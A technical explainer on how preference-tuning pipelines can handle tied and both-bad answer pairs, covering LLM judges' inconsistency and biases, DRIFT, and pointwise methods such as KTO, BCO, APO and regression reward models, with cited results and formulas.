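A pipeline can also use a general-purpose language model to choose the better answer, which avoids training its own labeller and costs far less than human judgement. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 19,500 judgements by a cheap model cost less than $7, while the same work by people would cost about $82,000 and take 100 days.

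One experiment measured how often judges contradict themselves. Each judge compared every pair of answers in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie. A pair counted as inconsistent if the two verdicts didn't match. The easy pairs came from six models of very different ability, and the close pairs came from a single model.

| Judge | Inconsistent on easy pairs | Inconsistent on close pairs |
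|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

A judge that chose at random would be inconsistent on 50% of pairs, so GPT-4o-mini was no more consistent than chance when the answers were close. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better. The human figure isn't quite comparable because different people judged the two orders, so some of the inconsistency is ordinary disagreement.

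A team breaking ties during training would also have close pairs from one model, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair, which reduced inconsistency by 16.1%. Panels of different models helped a little. Debates between copies of one model usually made the verdicts less consistent.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that inconsistent verdicts are less worrying than they look, because they often occur on the comparisons that matter least for ranking models. That is reasonable for evaluation, where the winner of a near tie makes little difference. But in training, each verdict becomes a label, so a consistent bias across thousands of near ties becomes part of the reward.

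LLM judges pick winners even when they score two answers almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two good answers to each of 29 questions 50 times, and also score each answer separately 50 times. The average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10 for one judge and 0.36 for the other. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict on that question. The test is small and both judges are old, but it comes close to asking a judge to break a tie.

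Letting the judge call a tie doesn't solve the problem, because judges differ widely in how often they do so. Removing the option is worse because, as *BayesJudge* proves, forced choices make it impossible to determine how common ties are. If a judge picks answer 1 in 60% of repeated judgements, there may be no ties, or 80% of the verdicts may be hidden ties, with 12% favouring answer 1 and 8% favouring answer 2.

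### What repeated judgements can and cannot fix

Judging each pair in both orders does remove one bias, the effect of an answer's position. *BayesJudge* assumes that position adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of whichever answer comes first, so averaging the log-odds from the two orders cancels it. Suppose a judge gives answer 1 a 70% chance of winning when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.85 and −0.20, and their average of 0.32 corresponds to a 58% chance. A pipeline that used only the first order would have recorded 70%.

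Many judges return only a verdict, not a probability. A common rule is then to keep a winner only if the judge picks it in both orders of presentation. This rule discards every verdict from a judge that always picks the first answer. It works less well against random picks, because a judge that chooses at random between two equally good answers will pick the same one both times in half of cases, so half of all true ties would still get a winner.

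Requiring a judge to pick the same winner in both orders strengthens a bias towards longer answers. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 70% of the time, independently in each order. The longer answer wins both times in 49% of such pairs and the shorter one in 9%, so the longer answer wins 84% of the pairs that receive a winner.

Majority voting has the same problem, because repeating the judgement makes the verdict more stable but also reinforces the judge's bias. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 judgements on average to match the verdict of all 50 trials with 95% probability. For the judge in this example, a majority of 11 would favour the longer answer in 92% of ties.

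*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) explains that if a judge keeps preferring longer answers, you can't tell from the judge's verdicts, however many you collect, whether those answers are better or the judge merely likes length. Separating the two takes an assumption or outside evidence. In tests on fifteen judges, cheap models showed a strong bias towards verbose answers and the most capable models showed none, so a team should test its own judge before using it to label data.

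Pairs that specialists carefully judged equal are a convenient way to test the judge for length bias. A team can have the judge pick a winner for each pair and count how often the longer answer wins. A result near 50% would suggest little length bias, but it wouldn't rule out bias from other features.

Whether to break a declared tie depends on its cause. If two answers got equal scores on a coarse scale, comparing them directly often adds information. If the annotator declared a tie because they couldn't check a technical claim, a specialist or a program that tests the answer can check it. If a competent annotator compared the answers carefully and found them equal, a language model's preference is weak grounds for overruling the tie.

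### Writing a winner when both answers are bad

When both answers in a pair are bad, a pipeline can keep the prompt and find a better answer to it. The new answer becomes the winner, and each rejected answer can be paired with it as the loser.

A person can edit one of the rejected answers. Suppose both answers to a question about cooking at high altitude claim that water boils at a higher temperature there. An editor can correct that sentence and leave the rest alone. The edited answer and the original then differ only in the mistake, so length and tone can't explain the preference. But two nearly identical answers make likelihood displacement more likely in DPO.

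A complete rewrite makes sense when neither answer is worth saving. It takes longer and changes many things at once, so a model may learn to prefer the writer's style along with the correct content. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier methods of this kind. Some treat a user's own example as better than anything the model wrote. Another has GPT-4 summarize what a dissatisfied user wanted and write an improved answer.

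Sampling new answers from the model takes the least effort, but the model has already failed at the prompt twice. If each new answer has a 10% chance of being acceptable, eight samples have a 57% chance of including an acceptable one, and it takes 22 to raise that to 90%. A person or program must then identify the acceptable answer, so sampling is most practical for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code.

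### DRIFT and the use of complaints

DRIFT samples a new winner without checking it. It starts from conversations in which a user was unhappy with a reply, so each prompt has a known bad answer but no preferred one. Such conversations are plentiful. In WildFeedback, a dataset of 88,920 conversations with ChatGPT, a GPT-4-based classifier found dissatisfaction in about 12% and satisfaction in about 5%.

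Training begins with 491 conversations in which a revised reply turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one. These already contain a loser and a winner. DRIFT then repeats two steps:

1. For each reply that a user disliked, the current model writes a new answer. Its prompt includes the user's complaint and an instruction to improve.
2. DPO trains the model for one pass, with the new answer as the winner and the disliked reply as the loser.

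Wang and colleagues compared this with a version of iterative DPO in which the model writes both answers but sees the complaint only when writing the winner. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. WildBench scores answers to difficult requests from real users, and the AlpacaEval 2 figures adjust for answer length.

| Stage | WildBench, 7B | WildBench, 14B | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B |
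|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 48.7 | 55.1 | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| After the 491 conversations | 49.1 | 54.9 | 42.1% | 45.8% |
| After two rounds of DRIFT | 51.7 | 58.3 | 42.7% | 44.9% |
| After two rounds of iterative DPO | 46.2 | 51.4 | 37.1% | 37.9% |

On WildBench, DRIFT added about 3 points to each model's score after the initial training, while iterative DPO lowered the scores. The 7B model peaked at 52.5 in the fourth round and fell to 51.2 in the fifth. The gains on AlpacaEval 2 are less convincing. The 7B model's uncorrected win rate rose from 37.7% to 46.6%, but after correction for length, most of the improvement came from training on the 491 conversations, and two rounds of DRIFT left the 14B model's score slightly lower than it was after that training.

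(The larger 14B gains in the paper's abstract come from a separate experiment on UltraFeedback.)

In that experiment, the losers were the rejected answers in UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 had scored, and the winners were again new samples. After two rounds, DRIFT scored 50.3 on WildBench with the 7B model and 59.3 with the 14B model, about the same as with real complaints. This suggests that the method depends more on poor answers than on dissatisfied users. Leaving the complaint and the instruction out of the prompt also made little difference. Both results are encouraging for applying the method to both-bad votes, which come without an explanation.

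The method's main weakness is that it doesn't check the answer it labels as the winner. If the new answer repeats the old mistake, DRIFT creates another pair of bad answers and labels one of them the winner. Wang and colleagues' theory doesn't remove this risk, because it assumes that a share of the new answers are better than the disliked ones. The proof sketch counts only the benefit from those pairs, so its conclusion also depends on the remaining pairs doing no harm on average.

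In WildFeedback, ChatGPT wrote the disliked replies and Qwen2.5 wrote the new answers. Some of the improvement could therefore come from moving away from ChatGPT's style rather than from fixing what users complained about.

People could compare a few hundred new answers with the replies they replaced to estimate how often the assigned winner is better. For both-bad pairs, a pipeline could also use a new answer only if a reviewer accepts it, and leave the prompt for a human writer if none passes.

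## Scoring each answer on its own

Training on pointwise labels, such as a thumbs-up or a score for each answer, doesn't require knowing which of two answers is better, so it still works when a pair has no preferred answer.

Suppose annotators score answers from 1 to 5, and the pipeline has a cut-off at 3. It labels scores above 3 as good and all others as bad:

| Scores | As a preference pair | As two labelled answers |
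|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | tie | good, good |
| 1 and 1 | tie | bad, bad |
| 5 and 2 | answer 1 wins | good, bad |
| 5 and 4 | answer 1 wins | good, good |

A half label would treat the first two pairs alike. With pointwise labels, the 4s become two positive examples and the 1s two negative ones, so training makes the model more likely to write the good answers and less likely to write the bad ones. The only other treatment of a both-bad pair that teaches the model to avoid both answers is writing a new winner. The drawback of pointwise labels is that in the last row they no longer show that the 5 was better than the 4.

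### Splitting a pair into two rows

Comparison data can often be split into individually labelled answers. When a pair has a preferred answer, the usual method labels that answer good and the other bad. A tie can be split only if the annotation form shows whether the answers were good or bad. "Equally good" gives two good labels and "both bad" gives two bad ones, but a plain "tie" on a form with no "both bad" option doesn't show which label applies.

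Chatbot Arena's four buttons provide enough information to label each answer good or bad. Out of 1,000 votes in the usual proportions, voters pick a winner in 643, call a tie in 187 and reject both answers in 170. If winners and tied answers count as good and all others as bad, these votes give 1,017 good answers and 983 bad ones. Of those 2,000 answers, 714 come from pairs that a filter would have deleted for having no winner.

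Some of those 983 labels are probably wrong, because a losing answer can still be good. A voter who picks a winner instead of pressing "both are bad" presumably finds the winner acceptable, but the vote doesn't show what they thought of the loser. A more cautious approach is to leave the losers out, which would give 1,017 good answers and 340 bad ones.

### How KTO learns from a single answer

The best-known method for tuning a language model on pointwise labels is KTO, or Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024). It is based on Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people value uncertain gains and losses. In this theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and each further dollar matters less to them as the gain or loss grows. They also feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size.

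KTO starts with a reward for each answer:

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is DPO's reward without the factor $\beta$. It is zero before tuning and positive if tuning has made the answer more likely.

In KTO, the reference point $z_0$ replaces the other answer that DPO uses for comparison. In theory, $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the tuned model and the reference model, which equals the average reward of the answers that the tuned model writes. Sampling those answers would be slow, so KTO estimates $z_0$ from the training batch. It pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt, averages the rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues don't use each prompt's own answer because people often chose those answers for being unusually good or bad, so their rewards are unrepresentative.

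A value function then turns the distance from the reference point into a number between zero and a fixed weight:

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r(x,y))\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

The loss is $\lambda_D - v$ for a good answer and $\lambda_U - v$ for a bad one. When $\beta = 0.1$, $z_0 = 0$, both weights are 1 and tuning has raised an answer's log-probability by 10, the loss is 0.27 if the answer is good and 0.73 if it is bad.

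The reference point discourages the model from indiscriminately raising the log-probability of every answer. If tuning had also raised the log-probabilities of the mismatched answers by 10, $z_0$ would be 10 and the loss on the good answer would return to its starting value of 0.5.

The S-shaped value function limits the effect of extreme examples. Its slope is 0.25 when the scaled distance $\beta(r - z_0)$ is zero, but only 0.007 when it is 5 or -5. KTO therefore learns little from a "good" answer that the model now considers very unlikely. This helps if the label is wrong, but hurts if the answer is correct and hard to learn. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, accuracy on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6% to 6.1%.

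Finally, the weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set the relative importance of good (desirable) and bad (undesirable) answers. With $n_D$ good and $n_U$ bad answers in the data, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend

$$1 \leq \frac{\lambda_D\,n_D}{\lambda_U\,n_U} \leq \frac{3}{2}$$

They suggest weighting bad answers more heavily for tasks such as preventing toxic output, where avoiding failures matters most. With equal weights, the full split of Chatbot Arena's votes has a ratio of 1.03, so it needs no adjustment. The cautious split, which leaves out the losers, would need a weight of about 2 to 3 on the bad answers.

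### What KTO does with a tie

Return to the two correct explanations of why the sky is blue, which an annotator called a tie. Suppose tuning has raised the log-probability of answer 1 by 10 and left that of answer 2 unchanged. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and a reference point of zero, their scaled rewards are 1 and 0. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each scaled reward up or down:

| Treatment | Push on answer 1 | Push on answer 2 |
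|---|---|---|
| Half label | −0.23 | +0.23 |
| KTO, both labelled good | +0.20 | +0.25 |
| KTO, both labelled bad | −0.20 | −0.25 |

KTO raises both answers, while the half label lowers answer 1 to bring it level with answer 2, even though nothing is wrong with answer 1. At the start of training, the half label has no effect, but KTO already pushes each good answer up by 0.25.

However, KTO doesn't reliably keep tied answers level. If both answers are good, it pushes answer 2 up more than answer 1, so the gap shrinks slightly. If both are bad, it pushes answer 2 down more, so the gap grows, and answer 1 gets the weaker correction even though tuning has already made it more likely.

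A tie should never be given an arbitrary winner for KTO. If a script enters the pair in both orders and splits each copy, each answer gets one good label and one bad label. Since $\sigma(u) + \sigma(-u) = 1$ for any $u$, the losses for those two labels always add up to 1 when the weights are equal, so the tie has no effect on the model.

### Training on one answer per prompt

If KTO doesn't need pairs, it should work with only one answer to each prompt. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback by keeping one randomly chosen answer from each pair, which halved the data. They started with Zephyr-β-SFT, a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

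| Training | GSM8K (school maths) | BBH |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO on pairs | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO on both answers | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO on one answer per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |

On these two benchmarks, KTO with half the data beat DPO by 10.0 and 5.8 points. The two methods scored within a point of each other on one general knowledge test and one programming test.

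A similar experiment trained Mistral-7B on OpenAssistant, a public set of conversations, and measured how often the tuned model's answers beat the dataset's preferred answers. DPO won 60.0% of comparisons, KTO with all the answers won 65.2%, and KTO with one answer per prompt won 63.1% with 72% less data. The 90% confidence intervals extend almost 4 points either way, so the one-answer version's lead over DPO could be due to chance.

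KTO also worked with very few good answers. After Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted 90% of the good answers and raised $\lambda_D$ to 13.33, a Llama-7B model trained with KTO still did better than one trained with DPO on the full data.

These results show that the two answers don't have to appear together in training, but the labels still came from comparisons. A "good" answer was one that had beaten another, and the datasets contained no pairs labelled as two good or two bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues call their way of splitting preferences naive and expect a more careful method to work better. Real ties would be a good place to test one.

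### Binary Classifier Optimization and its link to DPO

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) treat the task as ordinary classification in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method, BCO, trains the language model so that its DPO reward $r$, including the factor $\beta$, predicts whether an answer has a thumbs-up. The standard loss for such a classifier is $-\log\sigma(r)$ for a good answer and $-\log\sigma(-r)$ for a bad one.

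If a decided pair has a winner with reward $a$ and a loser with reward $b$, the sum of the two classification losses is always larger than the DPO loss:

$$-\log\sigma(a-b) \;<\; -\log\sigma(a) - \log\sigma(-b)$$

To see why, write both sides as logarithms. The left side is $\log(1 + e^{b-a})$, and the right side is

$$\log\big[(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{b})\big] = \log\big(1 + e^{b-a} + e^{-a} + e^{b}\big)$$

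The right side has two extra positive terms, $e^{-a}$ and $e^{b}$, so the DPO loss is small whenever the classification loss is small, even if the two answers never appear in the same batch.

The extra terms can be large when both rewards have drifted in the same direction. Suppose the winner's reward is −1 and the loser's is −3. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between them, which is 2, so it is 0.13, but the classification loss is 1.36. BCO reduces the difference between the two losses by subtracting a shift $\delta$ from every reward. The best shift for this pair is the midpoint, −2, which lowers the classification loss to 0.63 and leaves the DPO loss unchanged. In practice, BCO uses one shift for all the data, halfway between the average reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones.

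This theorem justifies splitting pairs that have a preferred answer into separately scored answers. It doesn't extend to ties, because a tie between two good answers has no DPO loss for the classification loss to bound.

Jung and colleagues also criticise KTO's reference point. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with KTO, $z_0$ soon fell to zero and stayed there. They argue that average rewards have to fall below zero as the model moves away from the reference model, so a reference point that can't be negative hinders the model. Ethayarajh and colleagues had expected $z_0$ to approach zero when the reference model has already been fine-tuned on the good answers. They consider this harmless enough to skip estimating $z_0$ in such cases.

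The main test used HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people scored the helpfulness of answers from 0 to 4. DPO trained on pairs in which the higher-scored answer was the preferred one, while KTO and BCO trained on the same answers with each one labeled separately. AlpacaEval 2 scores are corrected for answer length.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3.1-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
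|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 20.9% | 26.9% | 31.4% | 47.7% |
| DPO | 26.0% | 29.5% | 31.0% | 47.8% |
| KTO | 23.4% | 27.8% | 28.3% | 47.8% |
| BCO | 28.6% | 31.4% | 30.5% | 50.6% |

BCO did at least as well as DPO on three of the four measures and slightly worse on the fourth. Its leads on Arena-Hard were about as large as the uncertainty in each score, roughly 2 points either way. These results are good evidence that pointwise labels can replace comparisons on this dataset. But Jung and colleagues removed every pair with equal scores before training any of the models, and only KTO and BCO could have used those pairs.

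KTO may also have been at a disadvantage. All the methods in the table used a learning rate of 0.0000005, a tenth of the starting rate that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO. Jung and colleagues also report giving bad answers a weight of 1.58 when training on HelpSteer2, although bad answers already outnumbered good ones. If the reported weight is correct, the bad answers had about 2.5 times the total weight of the good ones, the opposite of KTO's recommended weighting.

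BCO and KTO also treat extreme examples differently. When a good answer's scaled reward is 5 below the reference point, BCO gives its update a weight of 0.99, compared with 0.007 in KTO. Jung and colleagues see this as an advantage, because BCO keeps learning from answers to which the model assigns low probability. But when Ethayarajh and colleagues added a similar logarithm to KTO's loss, the trained model's GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. The better choice may depend on the dataset, since KTO's loss would suit noisy labels and BCO's would suit clean ones.

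BCO has a clear advantage on both-bad pairs because it pushes both answers down and pushes harder on the one that tuning had made more likely, which closes the gap between them. In the earlier example, with scaled rewards of 1 and 0 and no shift, it pushes the two answers down by 0.73 and 0.50.

### When a good answer is worse than the model's own

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that whether an answer is desirable depends on the model being trained. If a model usually writes answers that score 9 out of 10, raising the probability of an answer that scores 8 makes the model worse.

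They propose several losses for different situations. APO-zero raises winners and lowers losers:

$$L_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Each term of the APO-zero loss contains only one answer, so the loss can be split and applied to unpaired data. Apart from a constant, the unpaired version is identical to KTO with equal weights and a reference point $z_0$ of zero. If $z_0$ stays at zero, as it did for most of Jung and colleagues' run, KTO is in effect unpaired APO-zero.

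Another loss, APO-down, lowers the probability of both answers but lowers the losing answer's more. It can't be split into a separate loss for each answer because one of its terms depends on the gap between the two rewards.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues tested only paired data, but their results suggest when a "good" label is harmful. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback pairs, in which about 80% of the winners came from weaker models, and on pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo had improved the model's own answers. The table shows the average change, in points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers:

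| Loss | Winners mostly from weaker models | Winners improved by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −0.74 | −1.68 |
| KTO, paired version | −2.89 | +0.79 |
| APO-zero | −1.99 | +2.93 |
| APO-down | +0.64 | −5.22 |

Losses that raise the probability of preferred answers hurt performance when those answers were weak and improved it when they were strong. On a newer version of the benchmark, all the losses did better with the weaker preferred answers, but APO-down still beat APO-zero on those answers and lost to it on the improved ones.

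The same problem would affect a tie between two good answers. If the answers come from an old model, labelling both as good may train a stronger model to imitate the older one. A team could check for this by comparing a sample of the tied answers with new ones from the current model. Labelling answers as bad carries less risk, since an answer that was bad in 2023 is usually still bad.

### A reference point for each prompt

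KTO and BCO judge every answer in a batch against the same reference point, although good answers warrant larger updates on some prompts than on others. Suppose 90% of the reference model's answers to an easy question are good. To write only those good answers, in the same proportions, a model would need to raise the probability of each by just 11%. If only 10% of the answers to a hard question were good, it would need to raise the probability of each tenfold. Two good answers to the easy question therefore need almost no change, and raising their probability a lot would lower the probability of other answers that are just as good.

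Terms that depend only on the prompt cancel in DPO but not in pointwise methods. Two methods from 2025 partly compensate for this by learning a quantity for each prompt.

In *Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor*, Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) train a small extra component that calculates a reference point from the prompt. Good answers should score above this point and bad answers below it. The loss has the same form as BCO's, with the learned reference point in place of the shared shift. They report competitive results without strict pairing, using data with one winner and three losers for each prompt.

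Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, instead learn the chance that an answer to a given prompt is good. Call this $g(x)$, and let $f(y \mid x)$ be the probability of an answer under a model that writes only good answers. If good and bad answers together must reproduce the reference model's distribution, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{good} \mid x, y) = \frac{f(y \mid x)\,g(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

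This probability can't exceed 1, so $f$ can't exceed $\pi_{\text{ref}}/g$, which gives the limits of 11% and tenfold. A second output on the language model estimates $g$, and in practice PIPA applies the formula to each token. On GSM8K and MATH, another set of maths problems, PIPA improved results by 3% to 10% over existing methods. Correctness is easy to check in maths, so these gains may not carry over to open-ended answers that people have to judge.

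### Reward models fitted to scores

A pipeline with numerical scores doesn't need a cut-off if it trains a reward model by regression. The reward model predicts the score $s$ of each answer, and its loss is the squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2$$

Regression preserves both the absolute scores and the difference between them. Two answers that both score 4 should each get a reward of 4, and two that both score 1 should each get 1. Suppose the reward model currently predicts 3.2 and 4.1 for the answers scored 4. The slopes of the loss are −1.6 and +0.2, so training raises the first prediction strongly and lowers the second slightly.

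*HelpSteer2-Preference* provides the most direct comparison between regression and Bradley-Terry reward models. Earlier comparisons confused the type of label with the quality of the data, since each dataset had only one type. Here, annotators scored both answers to each prompt and also chose between them, so both kinds of model could learn from the same prompts and answers. All of them started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. RewardBench measured how often they gave the better of two answers a higher reward:

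| Reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | 93.0% |
| Regression on helpfulness and four other qualities | 92.4% |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by preference strength | 92.7% |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry with preference strength | 93.7% |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differed by 0.3 points on RewardBench, which is well within the noise for a benchmark of 2,985 tasks. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss did worse, probably because it ignores how strong each preference was, whereas scores contain similar information. A team that already has reliable scores therefore seems to lose little by using regression, and it can keep every tie in its training data.

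Regression rewards are also easier to interpret, since a reward near 4 means a very helpful answer to any prompt. The best Bradley-Terry model in the study gave rewards between −33.5 and 2.7, which are meaningful only when compared with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. If both answers to a prompt are bad, regression can give both a low reward without a better answer for comparison.

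### Where pointwise labels go wrong

Pointwise labels are more sensitive than comparisons to how each annotator uses the scale. A lenient annotator might score both answers 4, while a strict one scores both 3. In a comparison, both would report a tie. But if only scores above 3 count as positive, the lenient annotator creates two positive examples and the strict one creates two negative examples.

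The best evidence that standards vary comes from Chatbot Arena, where the same voters became more likely to reject both answers over time. Agreement statistics are less informative because they don't separate strictness from real disagreement. In HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness was 0.791 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement on preferences rose from 0.489 to 0.878 after outliers and uncertain cases were removed, and this filtering makes it hard to tell whether scores or preferences are more reliable. Subtracting each annotator's average score would correct for strictness, but only if annotators saw answers of similar average quality.

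The cut-off between good and bad answers can matter as much as the annotator. For BCO, Jung and colleagues labelled only HelpSteer2's top score as good, so even an answer scored 3, or "mostly helpful", was labelled bad. This made 38.65% of the 14,442 answers good, or about 5,582. Since no pair had equal scores, each of the 7,221 pairs could contain at most one good answer. The other 1,639 pairs, or 23%, must therefore have been labelled as two bad answers, even though one answer in each had scored higher. A lower cut-off would have labelled some of those higher-scoring answers good, but it would also have turned other pairs into two good answers.

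The balance of labels affects the result too. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, so labelling only the best one as good gives three bad answers for every good one. Reducing $\lambda_D$, KTO's weight on good answers, has much the same effect as having fewer of them. When Ethayarajh and colleagues cut $\lambda_D$ from 1 to 0.5 on balanced data, BBH accuracy fell from 52.6% to 30.5%. Raising it to 1.33, which is within their recommended range, also lowered accuracy, to 45.4%, so that range is only a starting point for tuning.

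Imbalance can also distort BCO's shift. Suppose good answers have an average reward of 1 and bad ones −1, so the midpoint is 0. Averaging over a whole batch with one good answer for every nine bad ones gives −0.8 instead. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping separate running averages for good and bad answers and taking their midpoint.

Ma and colleagues deal with mislabelled negatives as well. They train a model to write like one particular user, with that user's texts as positive examples and other people's as negative ones. Many of the negative examples are perfectly good writing, so penalising them all would damage general skills. If a share $\alpha$ of the negatives are really positive, and $L^-$ is the loss for a bad label, the corrected loss on negatives is

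$$\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\Big(\text{average } L^- \text{ on negatives} - \alpha \times \text{average } L^- \text{ on positives}\Big)$$

The subtraction removes the part of the loss that comes from good texts with bad labels. Ma and colleagues report better results than their baselines, including KTO and BCO, on five personalised writing tasks. The correction might also suit the losing answers in decided pairs, since some of them are good, but using it there would require estimating how many.

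Scoring each answer on its own is most likely to lose small differences between good answers. Even with a five-point scale, HelpSteer2's annotators consistently preferred one answer in almost half of the pairs with equal scores, and a thumbs-up records less detail than a score. On RewardBench, adding comparisons after regression raised accuracy from 93.0% to 93.7%. This suggests that the comparisons contained information the scores didn't, though the gain is small enough to be partly chance. A pipeline can also use comparisons for pairs that have a preferred answer and pointwise labels for ties.

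Pointwise labels can't help with an answer that nobody could judge. An unchecked claim about a drug dose, for example, is no easier to score on its own than in a pair. Annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference could skip tasks they were unable to rate, and the final data excludes those judgements. Pointwise labels can help when only one answer in a pair is hard to judge. If answer 1 breaks off halfway and answer 2 contains the unchecked dose claim, the annotator can mark answer 1 as bad and leave answer 2 unlabelled.
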